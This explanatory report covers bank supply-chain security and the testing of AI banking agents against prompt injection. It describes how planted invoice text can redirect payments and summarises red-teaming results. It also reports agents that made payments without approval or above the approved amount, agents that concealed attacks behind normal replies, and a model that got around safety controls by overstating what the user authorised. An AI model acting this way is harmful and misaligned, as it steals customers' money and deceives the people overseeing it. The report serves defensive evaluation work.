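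Opet's most critical concern is that many SaaS products now connect directly to a customer's internal systems. Firms used to keep outside traffic away from their core systems by putting several barriers between a public website and the databases behind it. The newer connections use an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a fresh login. Opet gives the example of an AI calendar assistant with "read only" access to company email. An attacker who takes over the assistant can read the email too, because read-only access limits what an intruder can change but does not protect secrets. Opet objects that these connections combine two checks, who is connecting and what they may do, into one simple step, so a single stolen token may be enough to give an attacker access.

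Opet thinks the problem is getting worse. Some vendors gain privileged access to customers' systems without explicit consent, and vendors also depend on their own suppliers, which customers cannot see. AI agents add more of these connections, and more valuable ones. Opet says attackers have noticed, and he cites a Microsoft warning that Chinese state hackers were targeting common IT tools and cloud applications to reach the companies that use them.

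In the letter, Opet asks vendors to give security at least as much priority as new products, make default settings secure, and continuously show customers that their controls work instead of relying on annual compliance checks. He also recommends arrangements that give customers more control, such as running the vendor's software on their own systems. He wants customers to refuse direct connections between vendors' services and their internal systems until vendors offer something better.

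### The incidents behind the letter and the vendors' replies

Opet writes that JPMorgan's suppliers had "a number of incidents" over three years and that the bank had to isolate some of those suppliers, but he names no vendor and describes no particular incident. Banking Dive gave two possible examples. In 2024 JPMorgan disclosed that a flaw in outside software had let three employees see certain records of more than 451,800 retirement plan participants. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide and disrupted trading at the bank.

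Both events show how much JPMorgan depends on other companies' software, but neither shows that a vendor hurried a product to beat a rival. The CrowdStrike outage came from a security product, so buying protection can also increase a bank's dependence on vendors. A better test would be whether vendors that face strong competition release more flaws than vendors that face little. JPMorgan assesses many suppliers and may be able to make that comparison, but the letter doesn't include one. The bank is also not a neutral source, because it would benefit if vendors paid for more of the security work.

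Banking Dive reported that software security leaders welcomed the letter and that some wanted to go further and make vendors legally liable. In the two-bank game described earlier, a bank stopped rushing when it bore enough of the cost of incidents, and liability could have the same effect on a vendor. But liability would be difficult to apply. Brian Fox, a co-founder of the software company Sonatype, told the publication that no single party builds an entire piece of software, so a court might struggle to decide who should pay.

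TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience*, a reply from a SaaS provider, suggests another explanation for the incidents, that criminals moved on to suppliers because large businesses had spent years strengthening their own defences. If so, breaches at suppliers could rise even though vendors had become no more careless. The two explanations are compatible, and Opet's letter also says that attackers now target suppliers. SC Media's commentary *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* says the letter expressed a frustration many security leaders already felt. That is some evidence that other customers had similar experiences, though not that competition caused them.

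### What JPMorgan advised in 2026

JPMorgan's 2026 posts focus more on what companies should do for themselves. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026), published in March, recommends matching the controls on an agent to what it can do, so an agent that can only read, in a confined setting, needs lighter controls. The danger arises when an agent reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data and can also act on the outside world. A loan assistant that opens applicants' documents, looks up account records and sends emails would do all three. The bank wants controls that operate while such an agent is running, with records that nobody can secretly alter. It also expects vendors to show how they use customers' data and to be able to remove it from training.

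In April, JPMorganChase's *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026) set out ten actions for companies facing attackers who use AI. Several deal directly with security debt. The post advises firms to work through their backlog of known flaws, starting with internet-facing systems, and to tell senior leaders how old the flaws are and how many exceptions the firm has granted. It advises treating a persistent exception as a risk that an executive has accepted and must answer for. It also describes a breach at a major supplier as "your incident to manage", whoever was at fault.

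The same post urges companies to patch faster by finding every approval step that delays a security patch and creating an emergency route that skips the non-essential ones. Here speed helps security, because attackers have less time to use a flaw before it is patched. But a bad update can also spread faster, as CrowdStrike's did, so the post recommends automated tests, staged releases and the ability to reverse changes.

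The backlog may be growing mainly because AI has become good at finding flaws. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Patchmageddon*, a note for investors, cites a May 2026 report from Anthropic that software maintainers had patched only 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some of those flaws may have been reported recently, so the figure does not show how many will stay open for long. But if AI keeps finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, recorded security debt will rise even if no company rushes a release.

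By November the bank was describing a race that extended beyond software vendors. JPMorganChase's *200 days into the frontier* (2026) says that security has to advance "as companies race to deploy AI agents". It calls on chief executives to reduce the risk their companies have accumulated and to hold both product teams and suppliers accountable for security.

### The chain behind an LLM product

The customer-service assistant described earlier could depend on three outside companies. When a customer asks about a disputed charge, the bank's app sends the question to a software vendor, perhaps with some account details. The vendor's program adds instructions and relevant documents and passes everything to the model provider, the company that runs the LLM. The provider may rent its computers from a cloud company. The answer returns by the same route, and each company may keep a copy of the exchange.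 A bank can do without the software vendor by renting a model directly, but then its own engineers have to do the vendor's work.

| Company | Its part in the assistant | What the bank can check | What the bank will struggle to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Chooses the data and permissions the assistant receives | Its own code, access rights and records of use | AI features that staff switched on without telling anyone |
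| Software vendor | Adds instructions and documents, and connects to the bank's systems | Security test results, staff access, separation of customers' data, list of suppliers | How carefully the vendor reviews each new release |
| Model provider | Runs and updates the LLM | Terms on storage and training, the model version, answers to the bank's own test questions | The model's inner workings and much of its training data |
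| Cloud company | Supplies computers and storage | Location of the data, independent audit reports, history of outages | Day-to-day security practices |

The bank knows most about its own part of the supply chain and has a fair view of the vendor's, because it has a contract with the vendor and can ask questions. For companies further along the chain, it may depend on what the vendor passes on. The model provider is a partial exception, since the bank can test the model's answers itself. Those tests can reveal a change in the model's behaviour, but not who has access to the provider's stored copies of customers' messages.

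*Fortifying the enterprise* also tells firms to assess AI features inside software they already use. These features are easy to miss. A bank may have approved a document-management program years ago, before it had any AI. If the vendor then adds a feature that summarises documents, the bank's files may start going to a model provider that the bank has never reviewed.

A long chain of suppliers can also hide how much the bank relies on one company. Suppose a bank buys assistants from two vendors so that each can stand in for the other, and any model provider is unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the year, or nearly nine hours. If the vendors use different providers with unrelated outages, both assistants will be without their models at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If the vendors share a provider, that rises to nearly nine hours, and a serious breach at the provider could also affect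 both assistants. The bank has two contracts in either case, so it needs to ask each vendor which model provider and cloud company the vendor uses.

### What contracts can require, and who can insist

*Fortifying the enterprise* recommends that contracts with important suppliers require prompt notice of security incidents, a right to audit, and targets for restoring service after a failure. It also says firms should check whether suppliers meet these commitments. Each clause becomes harder to use when the supplier has suppliers of its own.

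Delays in reporting security incidents can add up along the assistant's supply chain. If each company has promised to tell its own customer within 72 hours, news of a breach at the cloud company could take three days to reach the model provider, three more to reach the vendor, and another three to reach the bank. The bank's customers could be at risk for nine days before the bank found out, even if every company kept to its contract. A better clause would require the vendor to obtain faster notice from its suppliers, or would have the model provider notify the bank directly.

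Audit rights have a similar weakness. The bank may be able to inspect its vendor, but a cloud company with thousands of customers is more likely to offer an independent auditor's report than to let each customer send inspectors. Such a report can be useful, but it covers a past period, which is why Opet asked for continuous evidence.

A contract for an LLM should also cover changes to the model. The bank needs notice before the vendor introduces a new version, and enough time to repeat its tests. Ideally, it could stay on the old version until it finishes testing, but if the new version contains a security fix, the bank would go without that fix in the meantime.

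The bank's ability to leave a vendor depends on the exit terms in its contract, which should require the vendor to return and delete the bank's data and help with the move. A replacement LLM will answer differently, so the bank would have to validate the assistant again. This will go faster if the bank owns its test questions and has kept the old results. JPMorgan also advises firms to plan how they would operate in a degraded state if a key supplier failed. For the assistant, that probably means sending customers to human staff, which works only if the bank still employs enough of them.

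A large bank can insist on these terms more easily than a small one. JPMorgan's technology budget is so large that a vendor would work hard to keep it as a customer. A bank with a few branches brings the vendor little revenue, and will probably have to accept the standard contract or go elsewhere. It may also have nobody who can interpret a technical audit report. If it depends on one company for the system that records its accounts, it cannot easily threaten to leave when that company adds an AI feature.

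Small banks could still benefit from JPMorgan's demands if vendors responded by making their products more secure for all customers. Secure default settings, for example, would protect customers that never asked for them. But if JPMorgan obtains a special contract, or runs the software on its own systems, smaller customers keep the weaker product.

In June 2023 three US supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. It covers planning, choosing a supplier, the contract, monitoring and termination. The agencies ask banks to take the most care when a supplier supports a critical activity, and a bank remains responsible for work that it hands to others. They suggest that banks consider contract terms on audit rights, incident notice, subcontractors and termination, among other terms. They recognise that some banks have little bargaining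 power, and say that such a bank should understand the risk a contract leaves it with and decide whether that risk is acceptable. The bank could also look for another supplier, do the work itself, or negotiate together with other banks.

The guidance is general enough to cover an LLM vendor, but like the OCC's 2017 bulletin, it does not have the force of law. Under the OCC and FDIC's new limits on what examiners may formally criticise, a small bank that signs a poor contract might receive only an observation, which it could ignore. US agencies can also examine some companies that serve banks, and the European Union directly oversees technology suppliers it considers critical.

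### The breaches at South Korean financial firms

In autumn 2026 a series of breaches in South Korea tested several parts of Opet's argument. The first, at Shinhan Bank, came to light on 30 September. The bank said that the breach had exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, including their names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. The intruders got in through a service that loan recruiters use, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026). Pape (2026) reported in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* that attackers entered other banks through similar services.

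KB Kookmin Bank reported only 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. By comparison, a breach at the online retailer Coupang a year earlier had affected 33 million users. BNK Busan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank also reported breaches, while Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected attempts but confirmed no leaks. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Lee that the attackers had targeted supporting networks, which are less secure than the banks' core networks, and so could take only some of the information.

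The total kept rising as firms checked their systems. On 6 October, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that at least seven institutions and 68,000 people were affected. A week later, regulators counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records. By 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents involving about 473,000 records, according to the Korean reporter 도 (2026) in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*. The firms included four banks, three insurers and ten electronic finance companies. Attackers also stole about 1 billion won (roughly $745,000), mostly from accounts in which small firms pooled customers' money, such as cryptocurrency wallets. Regulators had not found that any individual customer had lost money.

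Reports disagree about how sensitive the leaked data were. According to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026), regulators said the leaks did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. But 도, reporting on the same announcement, lists all three among the commonly leaked information and says regulators had found no leaks of account passwords. The Korea Times is probably wrong about at least names and identification numbers, because Shinhan had already said its leak included names, and regulators had said in October that identification numbers were among the leaked data.

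Several pieces of evidence suggest that the attackers used AI. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and investigators reportedly found traces of an AI tool for security testing. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, thought AI use was highly likely because human hackers would have needed weeks or months to attack so many firms. His argument is weaker evidence than the traces, since a large team could also work quickly. CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had used several AI models and was probably a Chinese speaker seeking money (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). But the personal details it found were inconsistent, and Lim warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese-language tool that others could use. On 14 October, regulators were still investigating whether AI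 was involved and whether one attacker was responsible (도, 2026, *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*).

Many firms had neglected basic precautions, whatever tools the attackers used. Regulators checked 555 financial firms in 12 areas and found deficiencies at 130 (23.4 per cent), according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The common problems were missing security patches, poor control of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak checks on who could use systems open to outsiders. The regulator's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements after repeated warnings.

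The breaches support Opet's warning about outside connections much better than the claim about competition. Services for loan agents gave outsiders a route to customer data, and the separation between supporting and core networks seems to have limited the damage. Missing patches and unsupported systems suggest that firms neglected old technology, but they do not show that anyone rushed out a new product. None of the reports connects the breaches to a bank's launch of an AI product. Competition could have contributed indirectly if firms spent money on new services that they should have spent on maintenance. Electronic finance companies and online investment platforms had relatively many deficiencies, which might reflect fast growth or small security teams. The inspection results cannot settle which, though budgets and staffing records could help. It would also help to compare the breach rates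 of the 130 deficient firms and the 425 that passed.

If the attackers did use AI, the breaches also show how security debt can become more dangerous while a bank does nothing. An obscure website for loan agents may once have been too much trouble to attack, but an AI agent can check thousands of such systems with little effort. A flaw that a reviewer reasonably graded as minor three years ago may now need urgent repair.

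South Korea's Financial Services Commission responded by telling about 580 firms to check every system that outsiders can reach. A firm that finds a serious flaw that could lead to theft or a data leak must stop the service and block outside access. If the firm cannot fix the flaw at once and the service is important, it may restart it with substitute controls, but only with its chief executive's approval. This ties the exception to a named executive, much as JPMorgan's April post recommends. The firms had until 30 November to check the systems in their registers and until 31 December to check those they had failed to register. The commission also plans to order firms to repair important, long-unrepaired flaws, and to charge them money if they do not comply. American examiners would often have to show financial harm before making a comparable demand.

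South Korea's "network separation" rules limit financial firms' use of outside AI and security services, and the commission has set up a task force on lifting them. If the rules were lifted, firms could use those services to find their flaws sooner, but they would also connect more outside software to their internal systems, which is the kind of dependence Opet warned about.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

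Model providers also use software from outside vendors. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in under 12 hours. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic used. Cathedral claimed that they found ways into sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

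According to Chowdhary, Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents had gained limited access. The companies agree that the agents got in, but outsiders should be cautious about both accounts, because a security startup gains attention from a dramatic result and a model provider has good reason to reassure its customers.

The incident is a clear example of Opet's point about suppliers that customers cannot see. A bank that buys an assistant from a vendor may know that the vendor uses Claude, but it is unlikely to know which sales or personnel software Anthropic uses. A model provider's sales system may well hold the names and contact details of the bank's staff, which would help a criminal write them a convincing fraudulent email. The flaws alone do not show that the software's makers rushed it to market.

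Model developers also had incidents involving their own AI agents in July and August 2026. A bank that relies on a developer's model should therefore ask how the developer controls the agents it uses internally, and whether the contract requires the developer to tell the bank if one of those agents reaches the bank's data.

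## Testing whether a banking agent can be misled

A criminal may be able to misuse a bank's AI agent just by sending a customer an invoice, without breaking into the bank or any of its suppliers. Suppose the bank extends its assistant to read a customer's messages and invoices and start payments. The customer writes "pay the plumber" and does nothing else. Before release, a security reviewer has to find out whether text written by someone else can change where the money goes.

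### How planted text could redirect a payment

To pay the plumber, the assistant finds the invoice in the customer's messages, reads the amount and account number, and passes them to the bank's payment software. Suppose a criminal has taken over the plumber's email account and added a passage to the invoice in a form the customer won't notice. The passage addresses the assistant and presents a transfer to a different account as a necessary part of the job. If this prompt injection works, the assistant gives the payment software the criminal's account number and may then tell the customer that it has paid the plumber.

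Everything else works as designed. The customer has logged in, the account holds enough money, and the payment order is in the correct format. An ordinary software test would give the assistant a genuine invoice and check the payment, then give it one with no account number and check that it stops. The bank needs those tests, but they cover only the inputs that the testers thought of, and a criminal will look for one that they missed. Blocking one wording leaves countless others for the criminal to try. The criminal can also send the same wording again, because an LLM that ignores a passage once may follow it the next time.

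A false account number can deceive the assistant without any planted instruction, just as it can deceive an accounts clerk. The reviewer should test with both false details and planted instructions, because a defence that strips instructions out of an invoice would leave the false number in place.

### What a test measures

Researchers run these tests in simulated banks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the first, as part of a larger set of tests. Its banking section has 11 software tools for the agent to use, 16 customer tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 9 attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal produces 144 cases. After each run, a program checks what happened in the simulated accounts. The researchers didn't use another LLM as the judge because the planted text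 might mislead it too.

The attack success rate is the share of attack runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. If testers attack the invoice assistant 1,000 times and it sends them the money 5 times, the rate is 0.5 per cent. The task success rate is the share of genuine tasks that the agent completes correctly. An assistant that pays 900 of 1,000 genuine invoices correctly scores 90 per cent. The reviewer needs both rates, because an assistant that refused to pay anything would have an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo measures task success with and without an attack, since planted text can disrupt the customer's task even when the attack fails.

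An agent can also look secure simply because it lacks the skill to do what the attacker wants. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary request, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

### What one success in 200 means

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When one attempt in 200 succeeds, *p* is 0.005, and the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 per cent.

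| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 per cent | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1 per cent | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts often break this assumption. If a criminal sends 500 copies of an invoice that relies on a trick the assistant always ignores, all 500 will fail, and the formula overstates the danger. A criminal who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

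Actual results can differ widely from the formula's predictions. VentureBeat's article on the February 2026 safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives Anthropic's figures for attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached the same level by the eighth attempt and nearly 100 per cent long before the 200th, so some of the test situations were probably much harder to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 per cent.

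In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. That is a good result, but an agent with a true attack success rate of 1.5 per cent would also resist all 200 about one time in twenty.

An attack success rate of 0.5 per cent might be acceptable for an assistant that only answers questions, but it is much more worrying for payments, because an attempt costs the criminal almost nothing and the bank may be unable to recover the money. If a criminal sends a doctored invoice to 100,000 customers and all of them ask the assistant to pay it, 500 payments will go to the criminal. At $2,000 each, the loss is $1 million. A criminal can also beat the average rate by renting the same model, practising on it, and sending only the wording that works best.

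### From AgentDojo to current models

In 2024, the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark even without an attack. Attacks against the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. The researchers mostly used a fixed, general-purpose message for these attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

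Zou and colleagues' *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants produced every type of forbidden behaviour in every model.

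Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, against 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a diverted payment, the figures were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. A bank that tests only what customers might type would therefore miss the more dangerous kind of attack.

Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single try produced between 20 and 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them in most models. These rates are higher than a beginner would achieve, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked, but they are a fair guide to what criminals who share methods with each other could achieve.

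*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that concentrated on attacks through outside material, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the lower rate, by the calculation above, an attacker with 500 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

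These rates cannot be compared directly with the much higher 27.1 per cent of 2025, because the two competitions calculated them differently. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging, and got 3.2 per cent overall. Dividing by submissions gives 12.8 per cent. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions and got 12.7 per cent for all types of attack. Dividing by attempts gives about 3.4 per cent. The scenarios and the definition of success also changed, so the difference in rates does not measure how much the models improved. A reviewer who receives a rate from a vendor should ask what the vendor divided by.

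Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of working attacks. Participants had an advantage over real criminals because they could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to attack, whereas a criminal could send a customer several messages over a month.

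The models in that competition are now about a year old, and their successors seem to be better defended. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Sol, published in October 2026, were 99.99 per cent robustness against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones. That is a failure rate of roughly one in 35 for indirect attacks. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect attacks.

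However, a newer model is not always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested many models, indirect attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model in the same family. This is another reason for a bank to repeat its tests after changing models.

Results also depend on the attacker. Gray Swan now has an automated attacker called Shade, which a developer used to test its own model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Shade plants text in recordings of 85 real agent sessions, and the model under test continues from there. The report warns against close comparisons between models, partly because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. An attacker trained against one company's models may make another company's models look safer than they are.

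*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports much higher rates for business documents. Planted text succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1 per cent, across six industrial tasks. For procurement, the task most like paying invoices, the rate was 62.8 per cent, rising to 74 per cent when the aim was to falsify the output. The models produced documents and could not move money, so the invoice assistant might do better or worse. Because published rates run from 0.5 to 65 per cent, a bank cannot rely on one of them and has to attack its own assistant, using the tools and instructions that assistant has.

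### Tests built for finance

Few tests use financial work, and some of those are narrow. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used only AgentDojo's banking section, to study whether an agent leaks data it sees during a task. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* attacks agents during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor calls it the only known test to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but the company sells protection against AI risks and benefits from alarming results.

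The *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests how agents spend small budgets with simulated sellers. It scored each model setup once per task, which is too few to find a failure that happens once in 200 runs. BlockRun develops the benchmark and also runs the service it used to access the models.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave a much fuller picture of how current models perform in a bank, but it did not include an attacker. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all. The models completed between 34 and 55 per cent of attempts in full, depending on the model and on whether the task involved a conversation with a simulated employee.

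Nine of the tasks required the agent to obtain approval for a specific payment or other financial action. Agents went ahead with the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them (16 per cent). In 31 the agent acted without approval, in 5 it exceeded the approved amount, and in 5 it paid $20.47 too little. In one case Gemini had approval for $43,650 and saw that its revised request was still pending, but transferred $51,800 anyway. Grok never broke the rule in 67 attempts, though it completed no more of the work than the other agents. These failures occurred without anyone trying to mislead the agents, and a criminal who did try might get a payment past such a rule more easily.

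The results also show how an average can mislead, because Sol's reliability varied widely between tasks. Sol fully completed 55 per cent of its attempts at tasks without a conversation. If every attempt had the same independent 55 per cent chance of success, Sol would be expected to succeed eight times in a row on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. It did so on 8 of the 25, and never succeeded on 5 others. The bank could limit an agent to the kinds of work it does reliably, but this would not protect the bank against prompt injection. An agent can pay genuine invoices reliably and still follow an instruction hidden in a false one.

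Rupawalla concludes that agents "should not yet be used unsupervised for financial workflows". Rupawalla has kept the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Defences and what they cost

A reviewer can start with the agent's permissions. In one of AgentDojo's defences, the agent uses the customer's request to choose the tools it will need before it reads any outside text. An agent summarising messages would therefore have no payment tool for an attacker to misuse. This filter cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, to 7.5 per cent. It doesn't work when the agent must read something before it knows which tools it needs. It also fails when the customer's task and the attack require the same tools, as they did in 17 per cent of AgentDojo's cases.

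The invoice assistant has that second problem because it needs the payment tool to do its job. The bank could let it pay only accounts the customer has already approved. This would block most diverted payments, but customers would have to add each new payee, such as a plumber, themselves.

A stronger design separates untrusted text from commands. One LLM receives only the customer's request and plans the steps. Another reads the invoice but cannot make payments, and it returns only an amount and an account number in fixed fields. The invoice can no longer add a step to the plan, but it can still supply a false account number, so the bank would need to check that number against a trusted record. Many banking tasks have this limitation. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that 11 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks leave details such as the payee or amount for the agent to read from data. The separate LLMs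 also make the product slower, more expensive and less flexible.

Banks can use cheaper defences that don't change the agent's design, such as a reminder telling the LLM to ignore instructions in documents, or a detector that scans documents for planted text. The detector in AgentDojo raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer genuine tasks. A detector that wrongly stopped just 1 per cent of genuine invoices would block 10,000 in every million. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may also fail once attackers adapt. AutoDojo, for example, uses an LLM to work out why earlier injections failed.

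Payment limits reduce the loss without lowering the attack success rate. In the example of 500 diverted payments, a limit of $200 per payment would cut the loss from $1 million to $100,000. The bank also needs a daily limit, or the criminal could split a large theft into small payments. Customers would have to pay larger bills themselves, and those may be the bills they most want help with.

Human approval can stop a false payment if the person sees the true details. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may carry out an attack and then give the customer a normal-looking answer, so the agent's summary is not enough. The payment software should show the payee and amount from the actual payment order and refuse to send money until the customer confirms. The software has to enforce this because, as Rupawalla's results show, agents don't reliably wait for confirmation. In fewer than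 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored from internal use, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

Approval takes the customer only a few seconds, but it removes part of the convenience the bank is selling. Customers who see the same screen twenty times a day may also stop reading it. The bank could ask for confirmation only when the payee is new or the amount is unusual, though it would have to decide what counts as unusual.

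Logs record what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved each action. They help the bank trace a theft and find other customers who received the same invoice. Logging barely slows the agent, but the logs cost money to store and protect because they contain customers' private data. Dziemian and colleagues consider agents' logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so the bank needs automatic alerts and staff to respond to them. When a customer uses another company's agent, the bank may not have a full log.

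Under a launch deadline, a bank would probably drop some of these defences sooner than others. It is likely to keep payment limits, which are simple, and a reminder or a ready-made detector, which takes little time to add. It is more likely to skip separating text from commands, since that may require engineers to redesign a product that already works well in demonstrations. It may keep its logs but postpone the alerts. It could launch with approval screens and remove them later, when managers see how many customers abandon a payment at that point. These are guesses based on how much work each defence takes and how many payments customers might abandon because of it. The studies tested agents and did not observe how banks decide what to release.

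Attack testing is also easy to cut. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. Few teams could do that in the week before a launch. A bank that is short of time could instead release the assistant with payments restricted to approved payees, and allow new payees once it has finished the separation work and the tests.

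## Community Bank's 2026 report of customer data put into an unapproved AI application

A bank that tests its own AI assistant thoroughly can still lose data through an AI tool it has never reviewed. In May 2026 Community Bank, a small bank in Pennsylvania, disclosed that sensitive customer information had ended up in an AI application it had not authorised. The bank called it an internal incident and reported no outside attacker. Security specialists call employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved "shadow AI". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this was the first time such use had led a company to report a material cybersecurity incident to the SEC.

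### What the bank disclosed

CB Financial Services, a listed company, owns Community Bank. In its annual report, filed in March, CB Financial Services (2026) reported $1.55 billion in assets, 12 branches and 172 full-time employees. It disclosed the incident two months later in a Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report important events between regular financial reports.

According to CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the bank learned of the incident on 5 May. The company decided on 7 May that it was material, meaning important to investors, and filed the report on 11 May. The exposed information included customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. A criminal with all three could try to borrow money in a customer's name, and the customer cannot easily change any of them.

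The incident did not disrupt the bank's operations, payment systems, core technology or customers' access to their accounts. The company expected no material effect on its finances but judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. It did not name the application or say how many customers were affected, how the data got into the application or how the bank found out. It was still investigating the cause.

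Some of these gaps closed in June. In *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, Pape (2026) reported that an employee had uploaded the data, and that the bank said it had reached the application's vendor before a model could train on it. If so, the bank avoided a serious problem, because an LLM can memorise details from its training data and repeat them to other users, and developers have no reliable way to remove a single detail afterwards. But the vendor had already received the data, and copies could remain in its logs or backups, or with another company if the vendor rented its model from one. The bank would probably have to take the vendor's word that it had deleted them all.

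Other accounts go beyond the evidence. The company described the application only as AI-based software, but Multimodal's *A bank filed an SEC report over an AI chatbot* calls it a chatbot. The bank's filing gives no motive, but Wilson Sonsini presumes that an employee wanted to handle customer information more efficiently, which is likely.

### Notices, legal claims and costs

CB Financial Services said in the filing it was notifying customers as the law required and was in contact with its regulators. Most states set a deadline for notifying affected people, typically 30 to 90 days after a company discovers or confirms a breach, according to Wilson Sonsini.

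By 12 May, the day after the filing, *Community Bank Privacy Incident* (2026), a page on ClassAction.org, was asking affected customers to come forward. CohenMalad's *CB Financial Holdings Data Breach Investigation, Lawsuit* made a similar appeal. Although the second title mentions a lawsuit, both pages describe lawyers looking into possible claims, and it is unclear whether anyone has since sued.

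The FDIC and Pennsylvania's banking department supervise Community Bank. No supervisor appears to have announced action against the bank, but that is weak evidence that supervisors were satisfied, because examiners' criticisms are confidential. Wilson Sonsini notes that sending customer data to an outside AI platform may violate the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires financial firms to safeguard such data. Such a violation could give an examiner grounds for formal criticism even if it caused no financial harm.

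The incident has had little visible effect on profits. The company earned $4.3 million in the second quarter, the quarter of the incident, according to Associated Press' *CB Financial Services* (2026). It had earned $3.9 million in the first, according to Quartr's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Excluding one-off costs would have raised second-quarter earnings by one cent a share, from 80 to 81 cents. With about five million shares, those costs came to roughly $50,000, and they may have been unrelated to the incident. The company may have counted some of its response as an ordinary expense, and legal claims could take years.

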